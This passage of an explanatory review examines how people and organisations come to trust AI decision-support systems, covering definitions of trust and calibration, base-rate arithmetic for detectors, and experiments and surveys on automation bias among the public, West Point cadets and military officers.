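# How organisations come to trust AI decision-support systems, and how that trust departs from the systems' reliability

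## How trust, reliance and reliability are defined and compared

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an identification, score, ranking or recommendation to use in making a decision. Hospitals use such systems to find tumours in scans, police forces to match faces, and armed forces to pick out possible targets. Someone in each organisation has to judge how far to depend on the output. Researchers study this judgement as trust and compare it with the system's performance. Their field grew out of work on autopilots and industrial control rooms, and much of its vocabulary comes from that work.

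*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aid for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. The aid's reliability is how often it is right on a stated task under stated conditions, so this aid has at least two reliabilities. A clinic where nine patients in ten have light skin would measure 93.5% overall, which matches the rate for neither group. The aid is trustworthy if it is good enough for the user's purpose. If the clinic wants 90%, the aid is good enough for light skin but not for dark skin. The standard also depends on the user. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a novice who would do worse alone might reasonably accept 85%, while an expert might want 95%.

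A doctor's trust in a diagnostic aid is her willingness to depend on it when she cannot be sure that it is right, based on what she expects of it. Reliance is acting on the aid's output, for instance by sending a patient home because the aid found nothing. The two often go together, but she may trust the aid and still order a biopsy because a missed cancer would do so much harm, or distrust it and follow it anyway because the waiting room is full.

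Most definitions of trust in machines derive from one that management researchers wrote for trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another" when it expects the other to do something that matters to it, even if it cannot monitor or control the other. They stressed that being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to machines, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and has something to lose. The agent can be a person or an automated system.

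The two definitions differ slightly. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances allow. A "willingness" comes one step after an attitude in this chain. Both definitions still separate trust from the act, so researchers can ask whether the people who trust a system are the ones who use it.

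Lee and See also identified three grounds on which people trust automation: performance (what the system does and has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A doctor might trust the melanoma aid because it was right about her last fifty patients, because she understands its method, or because she knows its makers designed it for clinics like hers. Trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile.

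### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See described how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. Trust that falls short of them is called distrust in their paper and undertrust in much of the later work. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular time and situation (temporal specificity).

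To illustrate the difference, suppose an aid identifies vehicles in camera images. Its perceptual performance, meaning how well it detects or identifies things in images or other sensor data, depends heavily on the light. It is right on 97.5% of day images and 60% of night images. Its user, working alone, is right on 81.25% of day images and 75% of night images. Of every 1,000 images, 800 are taken during the day and 200 at night.

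| Who decides | Right by day (of 800) | Right by night (of 200) | Right overall (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 780 | 120 | 900 (90%) |
| Person alone | 650 | 150 | 800 (80%) |
| Aid by day, person by night | 780 | 150 | 930 (93%) |

A user who knows only the averages will follow the aid every time, because its 90% accuracy beats her own 80%. Her trust is calibrated in the crude sense that it matches the overall figure, but it leads to 30 avoidable errors in every 1,000 images, because 80 of the aid's 100 errors fall at night. A user who hears "90% reliable" and so relies on her own judgement in a tenth of cases, regardless of the light, does worse, at 89%. A user can reach 93% only by trusting the aid differently by day and at night.

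The averages also depend on the operating conditions, which are the image quality, population, workload and setting in which an organisation uses a system. If the share of day images drops below 48%, the person alone outperforms the aid alone. A unit that tested the aid in summer could fall below that share during a northern winter, even though the software had not changed.

For this reason Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, define calibrated trust relative to a given user and a given scenario. They count trust in a system as calibrated overall only when it is calibrated for all users and all scenarios. Hardly any organisation could meet that standard, but it rules out the habit of comparing one trust score with one reliability score. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, ran into this problem with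 a chatbot they built to make that comparison while people used it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task. They concluded that the comparison should use the underlying evidence rather than the difference between two summary numbers.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

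Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for bad reliance on automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

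In a single decision, a person can follow right advice, reject wrong advice, follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, connect following wrong advice with overtrust and rejecting right advice with undertrust. Automation bias is the tendency to act on wrong automated advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice despite evidence that it is better than the alternative. Researchers have often observed this aversion after people see an algorithm make a mistake.

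One bad outcome does not prove that trust was misplaced. A person who follows the vehicle aid by day is right to do so but will still accept 20 wrong identifications in every 800. Overtrust shows in a pattern of decisions, such as following the aid just as readily at night. An inquiry that works backwards from a single disaster can easily miss this, since the same habit may have produced hundreds of correct decisions beforehand.

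### How people form beliefs about a system

People cannot directly observe how trustworthy a system is. Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model proposes that they infer it from what they can observe, in the same way that psychologists say people judge one another. For example, someone might infer that a person who wears colourful clothes and talks a lot is an extravert.

The system has characteristics such as its accuracy on a given data set, its training data, its interface and the company behind it. The user has standards, which Schlicker and colleagues picture as a list of requirements. The system's actual trustworthiness for that user is how far its characteristics meet those requirements. She cannot observe this directly, so she relies on cues, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a company logo, a wrong answer last week or a remark from a colleague. From these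 she marks some requirements as met and others as unmet, and leaves the rest blank. The list as she has marked it is the system's perceived trustworthiness.

How close she comes to the truth depends on the cues and on what she makes of them:

- A cue has to be relevant. Results on the task itself are relevant, the popularity of a brand much less so, and a humanlike manner may tell her nothing, since a designer can give one to any system.
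- It has to be available. The quality of the training data matters a great deal, and users often have no access to it.
- She has to detect it. A faint link or a hurried shift can prevent that.
- She has to weigh it properly. Lay people seem to let a few experiences of their own outweigh large-scale testing, and errors at the start of use may count for more than the same errors later.

If the maker of the melanoma aid never published the figure for dark skin, a doctor who weighs every cue sensibly may still form a belief that is justified but inaccurate. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such a user of badly calibrated trust. The doctor lacked a cue that someone else had. Much of the research on explaining AI outputs is an attempt to supply such cues.

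In the model, a person is ready to trust once she perceives that enough items on the list are met, and people with a stronger general tendency to trust need fewer. The threshold for then acting on that trust rises with the expected harm and falls with the expected benefit.

In an organisation, the user is rarely the first to judge a system. Schlicker and colleagues describe how judgements pass from one party to another. A designer tests the system and writes up some of the results. A certification body reads the write-up, perhaps runs its own tests, and issues a label. Senior managers see the label, buy the system and give a speech supporting it. The end user hears the speech and sees the label and the system's on-screen output. Her complaints or praise then reach colleagues, managers and designers. Schlicker and colleagues call cues primary when they come directly from the system and secondary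 when they come from another party's judgement.

People need secondary cues because few of them have the time or skill to test software. Lee and See note that people trust engineers in much the same way, because of the education and regulation behind the profession. But each party judges by its own standards. The designer may want to beat the best existing system on a benchmark, the certifier to satisfy an agreed list of criteria, and the managers to cut costs. A doctor who sees a system labelled "trustworthy" can easily assume that somebody checked what she would have checked. Most users get their beliefs about a technology's maturity, meaning how well developed, tested and ready for use it is, second-hand in this way. An independent validation is a test by someone other than the maker, ideally on the user's own cases. It produces a new primary cue instead of passing on earlier judgments.

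### A detector with 99% accuracy and 9% true alarms

Figures can mislead later readers even when everyone passes them on honestly. Schlicker and colleagues mention a designer who tells the certifier a system's accuracy but not its precision (the share of alarms that are real) or recall (the share of real cases the system finds). For a weapon detector, that omission can hide a lot.

Suppose the detector catches 99% of weapons and wrongly flags 1% of harmless bags. A security service installs it where 100 bags in every 100,000 contain a weapon. This share, 0.1%, is the base rate: the proportion of all cases in which the thing looked for is really present. The detector flags 99 of the 100 weapons. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless bags, which makes 999 false alarms. Of 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or 9%. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

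share of alarms that are real = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If the maker had tested the same detector on a collection in which half the bags held weapons, 99% of its alarms would have been real. Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference, because it is 99% in both settings. That figure is also less impressive than it sounds, since a device that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% of the bags at this entrance correctly.

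The detector stays silent on 98,902 bags and misses only one weapon among them, so a guard can rely on its silence almost completely, but any given alarm is probably false. Trusting the silence much more than the alarms is an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. A manager who has read "99% accurate" and treats each alarm as near proof badly overtrusts the alarms. A guard who has opened ten harmless bags for every weapon may trust them too little and stop searching properly, which would also be a mistake, because an alarm raises the chance of a weapon about ninetyfold. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and traced them in many cases to a failure to consider the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. For half of the alarms at this entrance to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless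 bag in a thousand.

### Trust built into an organisation

When the security service decides how many guards to employ, it makes an assumption about how many of the detector's alarms will be real. Planners who expect nearly every alarm to be real will allow for about 100 searches per 100,000 bags, which take a little over eight hours at five minutes each. The detector actually raises 1,098 alarms, which take about 92 hours to check. Guards who have only eight hours can't search carefully, whether or not they trust the detector.

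Organisational trust in this sense lies in an institution's purchases, procedures, staffing and time limits. Suppose the melanoma clinic buys its aid because of the 95% figure. To pay for it, the managers stop having a second doctor look at doubtful cases. A new procedure requires doctors to give a written reason for overruling the aid but not for following it, and appointments shrink from fifteen minutes to eight. A doctor who suspects that the aid does badly on dark skin now has no colleague to ask and no time for a full examination of her own, and she has to fill in a form if she disagrees. She will probably follow the aid in most cases, so her reliance on it will be high even though her trust in it is low.

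Mayer and colleagues noted that an employee may cooperate with a person he does not trust, and even appear to trust him, because of control mechanisms or because he has no alternative. Schlicker and colleagues add that time pressure or social conformity can produce behaviour that only looks like trust. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "automation abuse" for cases in which designers automate functions and managers introduce them without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks have not been automated, and they argued that this can promote both misuse and disuse.

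So a survey of staff attitudes may reveal little about how much an organisation depends on a system, and training staff to be more sceptical may change little if appointments still last eight minutes. An organisation can also go on trusting a system when nobody there is still deciding whether to trust it. Mayer and colleagues cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, in which a person recognises a risk and chooses to accept it, and confidence, in which the person never considers an alternative. Managers who weighed up the aid before buying it were trusting it, but a doctor who joins the clinic five years later and has never worked without the aid may have only confidence.

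### Why people check a reliable system less

High reliability creates a difficulty because it gives people less reason to check a system's advice. Suppose that checking a piece of advice takes one minute. If the system errs once in 20 cases, a diligent checker finds an error about every 20 minutes. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, she finds one about every 17 hours, which is more than two working days spent mostly confirming correct advice. The expected benefit of a check is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check will catch it, times the harm avoided. As errors become rarer, this benefit shrinks but each check takes just as long, so a careful person with other work to do can reasonably check less.

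A more accurate system can still leave an organisation with more uncaught errors if staff check its output less carefully. A system that is right in 95% of 10,000 cases makes 500 errors, and if staff catch 90% of them, 50 get through. A better version that is right in 99% of cases makes only 100 errors, but if staff have relaxed and catch only 40%, 60 get through. These catch rates are invented for illustration, and with a milder drop in attention the better system would let through far fewer errors than the old one. But a manager who looks only at the software's accuracy would not notice if the loss of vigilance had cancelled out the improvement.

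When errors are rare, users also learn very little about a system's reliability from using it. A system that errs once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of handling 100 cases without a mistake, and one that errs five times as often has about a 61% chance. So a doctor who has seen 100 correct answers in a row can hardly tell which of the two systems she is using.

Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation, along with workload, among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Surprisingly, the people with more trusting attitudes were the better monitors. Lee and See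 suggest, as something for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. The result is at least a reason not to infer how closely people will watch automation from what they say about it.

### Whether trust is the right concept

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. They hold that trusting someone means counting on that person's good will or sense of obligation. A machine has neither, so people can only rely on software, as they rely on a chair. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes the charge that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense". Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust gives the charge some support, because it covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition.

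That limit depends on how people perceive AI systems, however, and so does the reply from Everett and colleagues. They grant that trust in AI may strictly be a conceptual error, but hold that whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question that can be measured. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say the same of the moon or the number five. This finding justifies studying the attitude but does not show that the attitude is warranted. The choice of word matters little to an organisation, because a belief that the melanoma aid is 95% accurate on dark skin is false whether or not it is called trust. Good will does matter in the people who decided which figures to publish. As Schlicker and colleagues observe, trust in a system often results from trust in others who have assessed it, and those others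 can betray that trust in the full sense.

A more damaging criticism, made by Benk and Sokol (2026) in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is that researchers treat trust and reliance as distinct in theory but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users agree with the AI. Agreement is a poor measure even of reliance. In the vehicle example, if each image allows only two answers and the errors of person and aid are unrelated, the two will agree on about 80% of day images even if the person never sees the advice. Researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone, and whether the advice the person followed was right.

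Studies that measure attitude and behaviour separately find that the two diverge, which is the best argument for keeping both concepts. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, also a preprint, in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about as much in response to either. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, reliance fell by less than trust ratings did. The review is small, and most of its studies did not measure how behaviour changed after an error. In a wider survey of 96 papers on calibrating trust, Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies, only online and laboratory ones. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited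 experts. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they provide much less evidence about trust in settings such as a clinic with a procurement contract and eight-minute appointments.

Benk and Sokol also argue that calibrated trust presupposes that somebody can tell whether the advice was correct, while many real decisions have no agreed answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an aid for the shorter of two paths, follows its correct recommendation, and is hurt in a storm because that path has no trees for shelter. The aid deserved trust about which path was shorter, but the hiker needed help with which was safer. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Identifying a weapon, a face or a tumour is usually such a problem, but deciding what to do next often is not. A guard can check whether a bag contains a weapon by opening it. The decision to evacuate the building on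 a 9% chance of a weapon also depends on what an evacuation costs and who might be hurt in the rush, which no figure for the detector's reliability includes.

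## Aircraft identification tests: what a label of thorough testing does to trust

Most users learn second-hand how mature a system is. Two experiments measured how much such information changes what people do by attaching different labels to the same kind of advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries ranging from the United States and Sweden to China and Russia. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey.

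### The task and the labels

Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aeroplane. In the five easier test rounds, they could see enough of each feature to work out the answer. In the harder ones, a feature could be completely hidden.

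After giving a first answer, the participant received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the team could not be reached and the first answer was final.

With each recommendation, participants read that its source either had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. They saw no accuracy figure and did not learn who had done the testing. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, they could directly measure how participants' beliefs about the source's maturity affected their reliance on it.

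They also randomised whether the advice was right. It was right about half the time under either label, so with two possible answers it was no better than guessing. Participants did not know this. Paying attention to the label did not help them on average, although outside the laboratory a record of thorough testing is usually some evidence of quality.

### A small effect among the public

The 9,000 adults changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the well-tested label raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, after Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for age, sex, education and other factors. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points compared with easier ones.

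The label's effect varied with people's general trust in AI, measured with a seven-statement questionnaire, and with their practice scores. People with above-median trust were substantially more likely to switch when they read that the algorithm had been extensively tested. The label made less difference to those below the median. People with a perfect practice score switched in about 20% of cases when the algorithm was labelled well tested and 16% when it was labelled unfinished. Those who had done badly in practice switched at much the same rate under both labels, and those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time.

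Participants switched their answers most readily for a human analyst when the adviser was labelled well tested, but favoured the AI when the adviser was labelled as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained human because they expect the human to make mistakes.

### Knowledge of AI and the automation bias curve

Horowitz and Kahn's main prediction was that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, people with a limited background would rely on it too much, and people with a strong background would rely on it about as much as they should. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

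They measured background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined a two-question quiz, familiarity with AI from the news or other people, and experience such as programming. In their model, the predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among people with the least background, automation bias at low levels of knowledge, and a levelling-off at high levels.

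The right-hand side of this curve is less secure than the left. With a person's other characteristics held fixed, the fitted model is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

where *x* is the background score and the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. The curve peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, so for most people the model links more background with more switching. (The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22.) The formula gives 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background at all. Very few people were near the top in any case: only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

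The term "automation bias" also doesn't quite fit the peak, because the curve counts every change of answer, including changes that followed correct advice. A group that changes its answers more often may be correcting more of its errors as well as making new ones.

A separate analysis gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. On a two-way choice, every switch either corrects an error or introduces one. Horowitz and Kahn calculated what share of switches after AI advice were corrections among people who had scored below 60% in practice. This share rose from around 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Someone who was guessing and switched blindly would be expected to get 50%. So the people who knew more about AI seem to have chosen better when to follow it, although they may also have studied the pictures more carefully.

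### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues recruited their cadets from a compulsory course in international relations. They invited 529, and 236 took part in return for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was the people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Either result was plausible. Officers who prepare for fast-moving combat might be more inclined to hand decisions to a machine. But West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and its theme for that academic year was humans and machines on the battlefield.

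| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, model's prediction for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

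The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The matched public switched at nearly the same rate for both, though an effect as small as the 1.7 points in the full survey would be hard to detect among 702 people. Neither group treated an AI very differently from a human. The absolute rates are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's summary tables list overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about double the rates above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

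On the seven-statement questionnaire, the two groups had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), but their answers to individual statements differed much more. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree. For the statement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, it was minus 6.9% among cadets and plus 26.6% among the public. Cadets were also more likely to call AI both exciting (79.5% against 61.6%) and dangerous (36.2% against 16.2%). A manager who looked only at the average would miss the groups' disagreement about how accurate AI is.

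### How often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice come from dividing the same numbers of switches by different totals. Cadets followed wrong AI advice 20 times in 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so 143 times in 1,592 (9.0%). These totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants received any AI advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such rounds is 524 for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9) and 1,560 for the public (702 × 5 × 4/9).

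The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them, and the statistical model leaves them out. Halving the totals gives error rates of 7.8% for cadets (20 in 258) and 18.0% for the public (143 in 796), close to the model's 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The model's figures are more useful because they estimate how often a person follows the AI when it is wrong. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public, although their rate is based on only 20 errors.

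The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But people can reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, and even someone guessing at random would start with a wrong answer in only half of those, so they could reject right advice in about 25% of all rounds at most, well short of 44%.

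The count must therefore include people whose first answer matched the advice and who sensibly kept it. If both groups were as accurate in the easier test rounds as in practice, cadets can have rejected correct advice in at most about 12% of rounds, and the public in at most about 24%. The two reported rates are also similar mostly because of how they are counted. Any group that seldom switches will keep its first answer in nearly all of the rounds with correct advice, which make up about half of the total. The 45% figure therefore overstates aversion, and it cannot show that the two groups are equally averse or that aversion is more common than automation bias.

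Even a person who does keep a wrong answer may not distrust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that she may simply be confident in her own judgement. She may also have ignored the advice. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes simulations of decisions about lethal force, and the results suggest that people do not always take an AI aid's data into account.

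The experiment also does not test the other form of automation bias, failing to act because a system raised no alert. When participants received no advice, they had no chance to change their answer, so the test could not detect errors such as an operator missing an aircraft because the screen stayed blank.

### Training or skill at the task

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the cadets' results. The difference in skill could also explain much of the pattern. Suppose a person identifies aircraft correctly with probability *p*, her adviser does so with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right exactly when *q* is greater than *p*.

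The matched public got 52% right in practice, barely better than chance. Someone at that level should follow any adviser she believes to be right more than 52% of the time. She could easily believe this of an algorithm that is still in testing, and then the label would give her no reason to treat it differently from a well-tested one. A cadet who is right 77% of the time needs a much better adviser. She might think that a well-tested algorithm exceeds 77% and that one still in testing does not, so the label should matter to her even if she knows nothing about AI.

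The 2022 survey gives this explanation some support. Its highest scorers in practice were members of the public without West Point's training, and they too responded to the label on AI advice. Skill also affects how serious an error is. A cadet who abandons a correct identification to follow bad advice becomes less accurate, but someone who is only guessing loses nothing on average by following it, so calling that person biased is a little unfair.

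There is also evidence against skill as the whole explanation. When Kahn and colleagues included practice scores in their model of wrong advice followed, the difference between cadets and the public remained statistically significant, and practice scores had no clear effect. This evidence is not conclusive, because skill could have two opposing effects that cancel out in the model. Skilled people more often start with the right answer, so they have more right answers to lose, but they are probably less willing to give them up. The model also does not cover the effect of the label, since the switching rates for each label are simple averages that are not adjusted for skill.

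AI background had no clear effect in the model either. This casts some doubt on the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, but it is weak evidence against the earlier curve, because the model fits a straight-line relationship and could miss one that rises and then falls.

The two groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets also had a professional reason to take the task seriously. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, since identifying an aeroplane takes no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. The first point is fair for accuracy, but the experiment measures willingness to follow an algorithm, which three years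 of using chatbots could easily have changed. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022.

Most importantly, the training was not randomly assigned, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was the cause. Press coverage went further, as in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz told the outlet that the results suggest such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy could test the claim fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half of a year's cadets to take an AI course in the first term, then testing everyone before the other half took it.

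### Surveys of serving officers

Most people who advise on buying or using military AI are older than the cadets, and the evidence about them comes largely from surveys. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The survey was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the scenarios combined several features at random so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one. Officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

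Average trust was 0.70 for technology with the highest precision and 0.59 for technology with the lowest. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. Trust was about 0.09 higher with international regulation than with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust averaged 0.47 at the highest level of deaths, 0.31 lower than at the lowest level, and this drop was almost three times the effect of precision. The officers seem to have judged whether they approved of the outcome as well as whether the technology would work. One wrote that he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Trust ratings like these are a poor guide to how an officer would treat a particular identification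 on a screen.

The survey has other limits. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, also by Lushenko, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers and says that it is not representative of the US military. The officers did not perform a task or receive any advice. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe technology that an army uses in the field, and specify details such as whether it flies and whether it carries out strikes.

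In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. These cadets trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, although the two studies required very different things of their participants and neither compared the two groups directly.

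Officers may also support a technology they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same war colleges, in which officers rated both their trust in a technology and their support for it. When machines supervised decisions on the battlefield, support was significantly higher than trust. Officers with more education trusted AI less. If senior officers support a purchase despite their doubts, the system can become part of an organisation's procedures before the people who will use it trust it.

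An Israeli study comes closer to real decisions. The researchers built a close replica of a military targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

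The West Point cadets had treated human and AI advisers almost alike. The stakes may explain the difference, since the cadets were identifying aeroplanes in a survey, whereas the Israeli participants were asked to approve strikes that would kill civilians. The Israeli participants may not have been averse to algorithms in the strict sense. Preferring a human source is an error only if the system's recommendations are at least as good, and approving fewer strikes that would kill many civilians may be sound judgement.

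The gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Still, details about a target give a person some way to assess a particular recommendation, which a general statement about past testing does not. Whether her decisions improve depends on whether the details are accurate and she has time to check them.

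## Experiments on what people expect a machine to see

The labels in the aircraft tests gave participants a reason to expect good or bad advice, but people also bring their own expectations to a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied these expectations in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. They showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post. The students had to say, with help from an automated aid, whether a slide contained a camouflaged soldier.

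At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who received an explanation of why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, whether or not it was reliable. Knowing which slides the aid was likely to get wrong would have helped them more.

### The expectation of near-perfect automation

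In experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe (2002) found that people spoke more favourably of automated aids than of human ones, but were more likely to neglect an automated aid's help. The researchers attributed this mismatch to a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever err. People with this expectation see a machine's mistake as a sign that it is broken, while they regard human mistakes as normal.

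A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an aid works properly and errs on one slide in 100, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and errs on one in four. She expects it to be right about 97% of the time. If it gets the first slide wrong, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is faulty to 74%, and she now expects it to be right only 81% of the time. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that a human colleague is competent and errs on one slide in ten, and a 10% chance that he is careless and errs on one in four. If he makes a mistake, the accuracy she expects of him falls only from 89% to 87%. She now prefers the colleague, and she has reasoned correctly from her beliefs. If working aids actually err on one slide in 20, her mistake was to expect too few errors from them.

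In one task in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict where each US state ranked for departing airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Participants who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, but people managed about two.

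### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies on what happens when people see a model err. In the first, 361 participants used application files to forecast how well business students had done on their course. Some began by watching the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the ten forecasts that counted towards a bonus would all be the model's or all be their own. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

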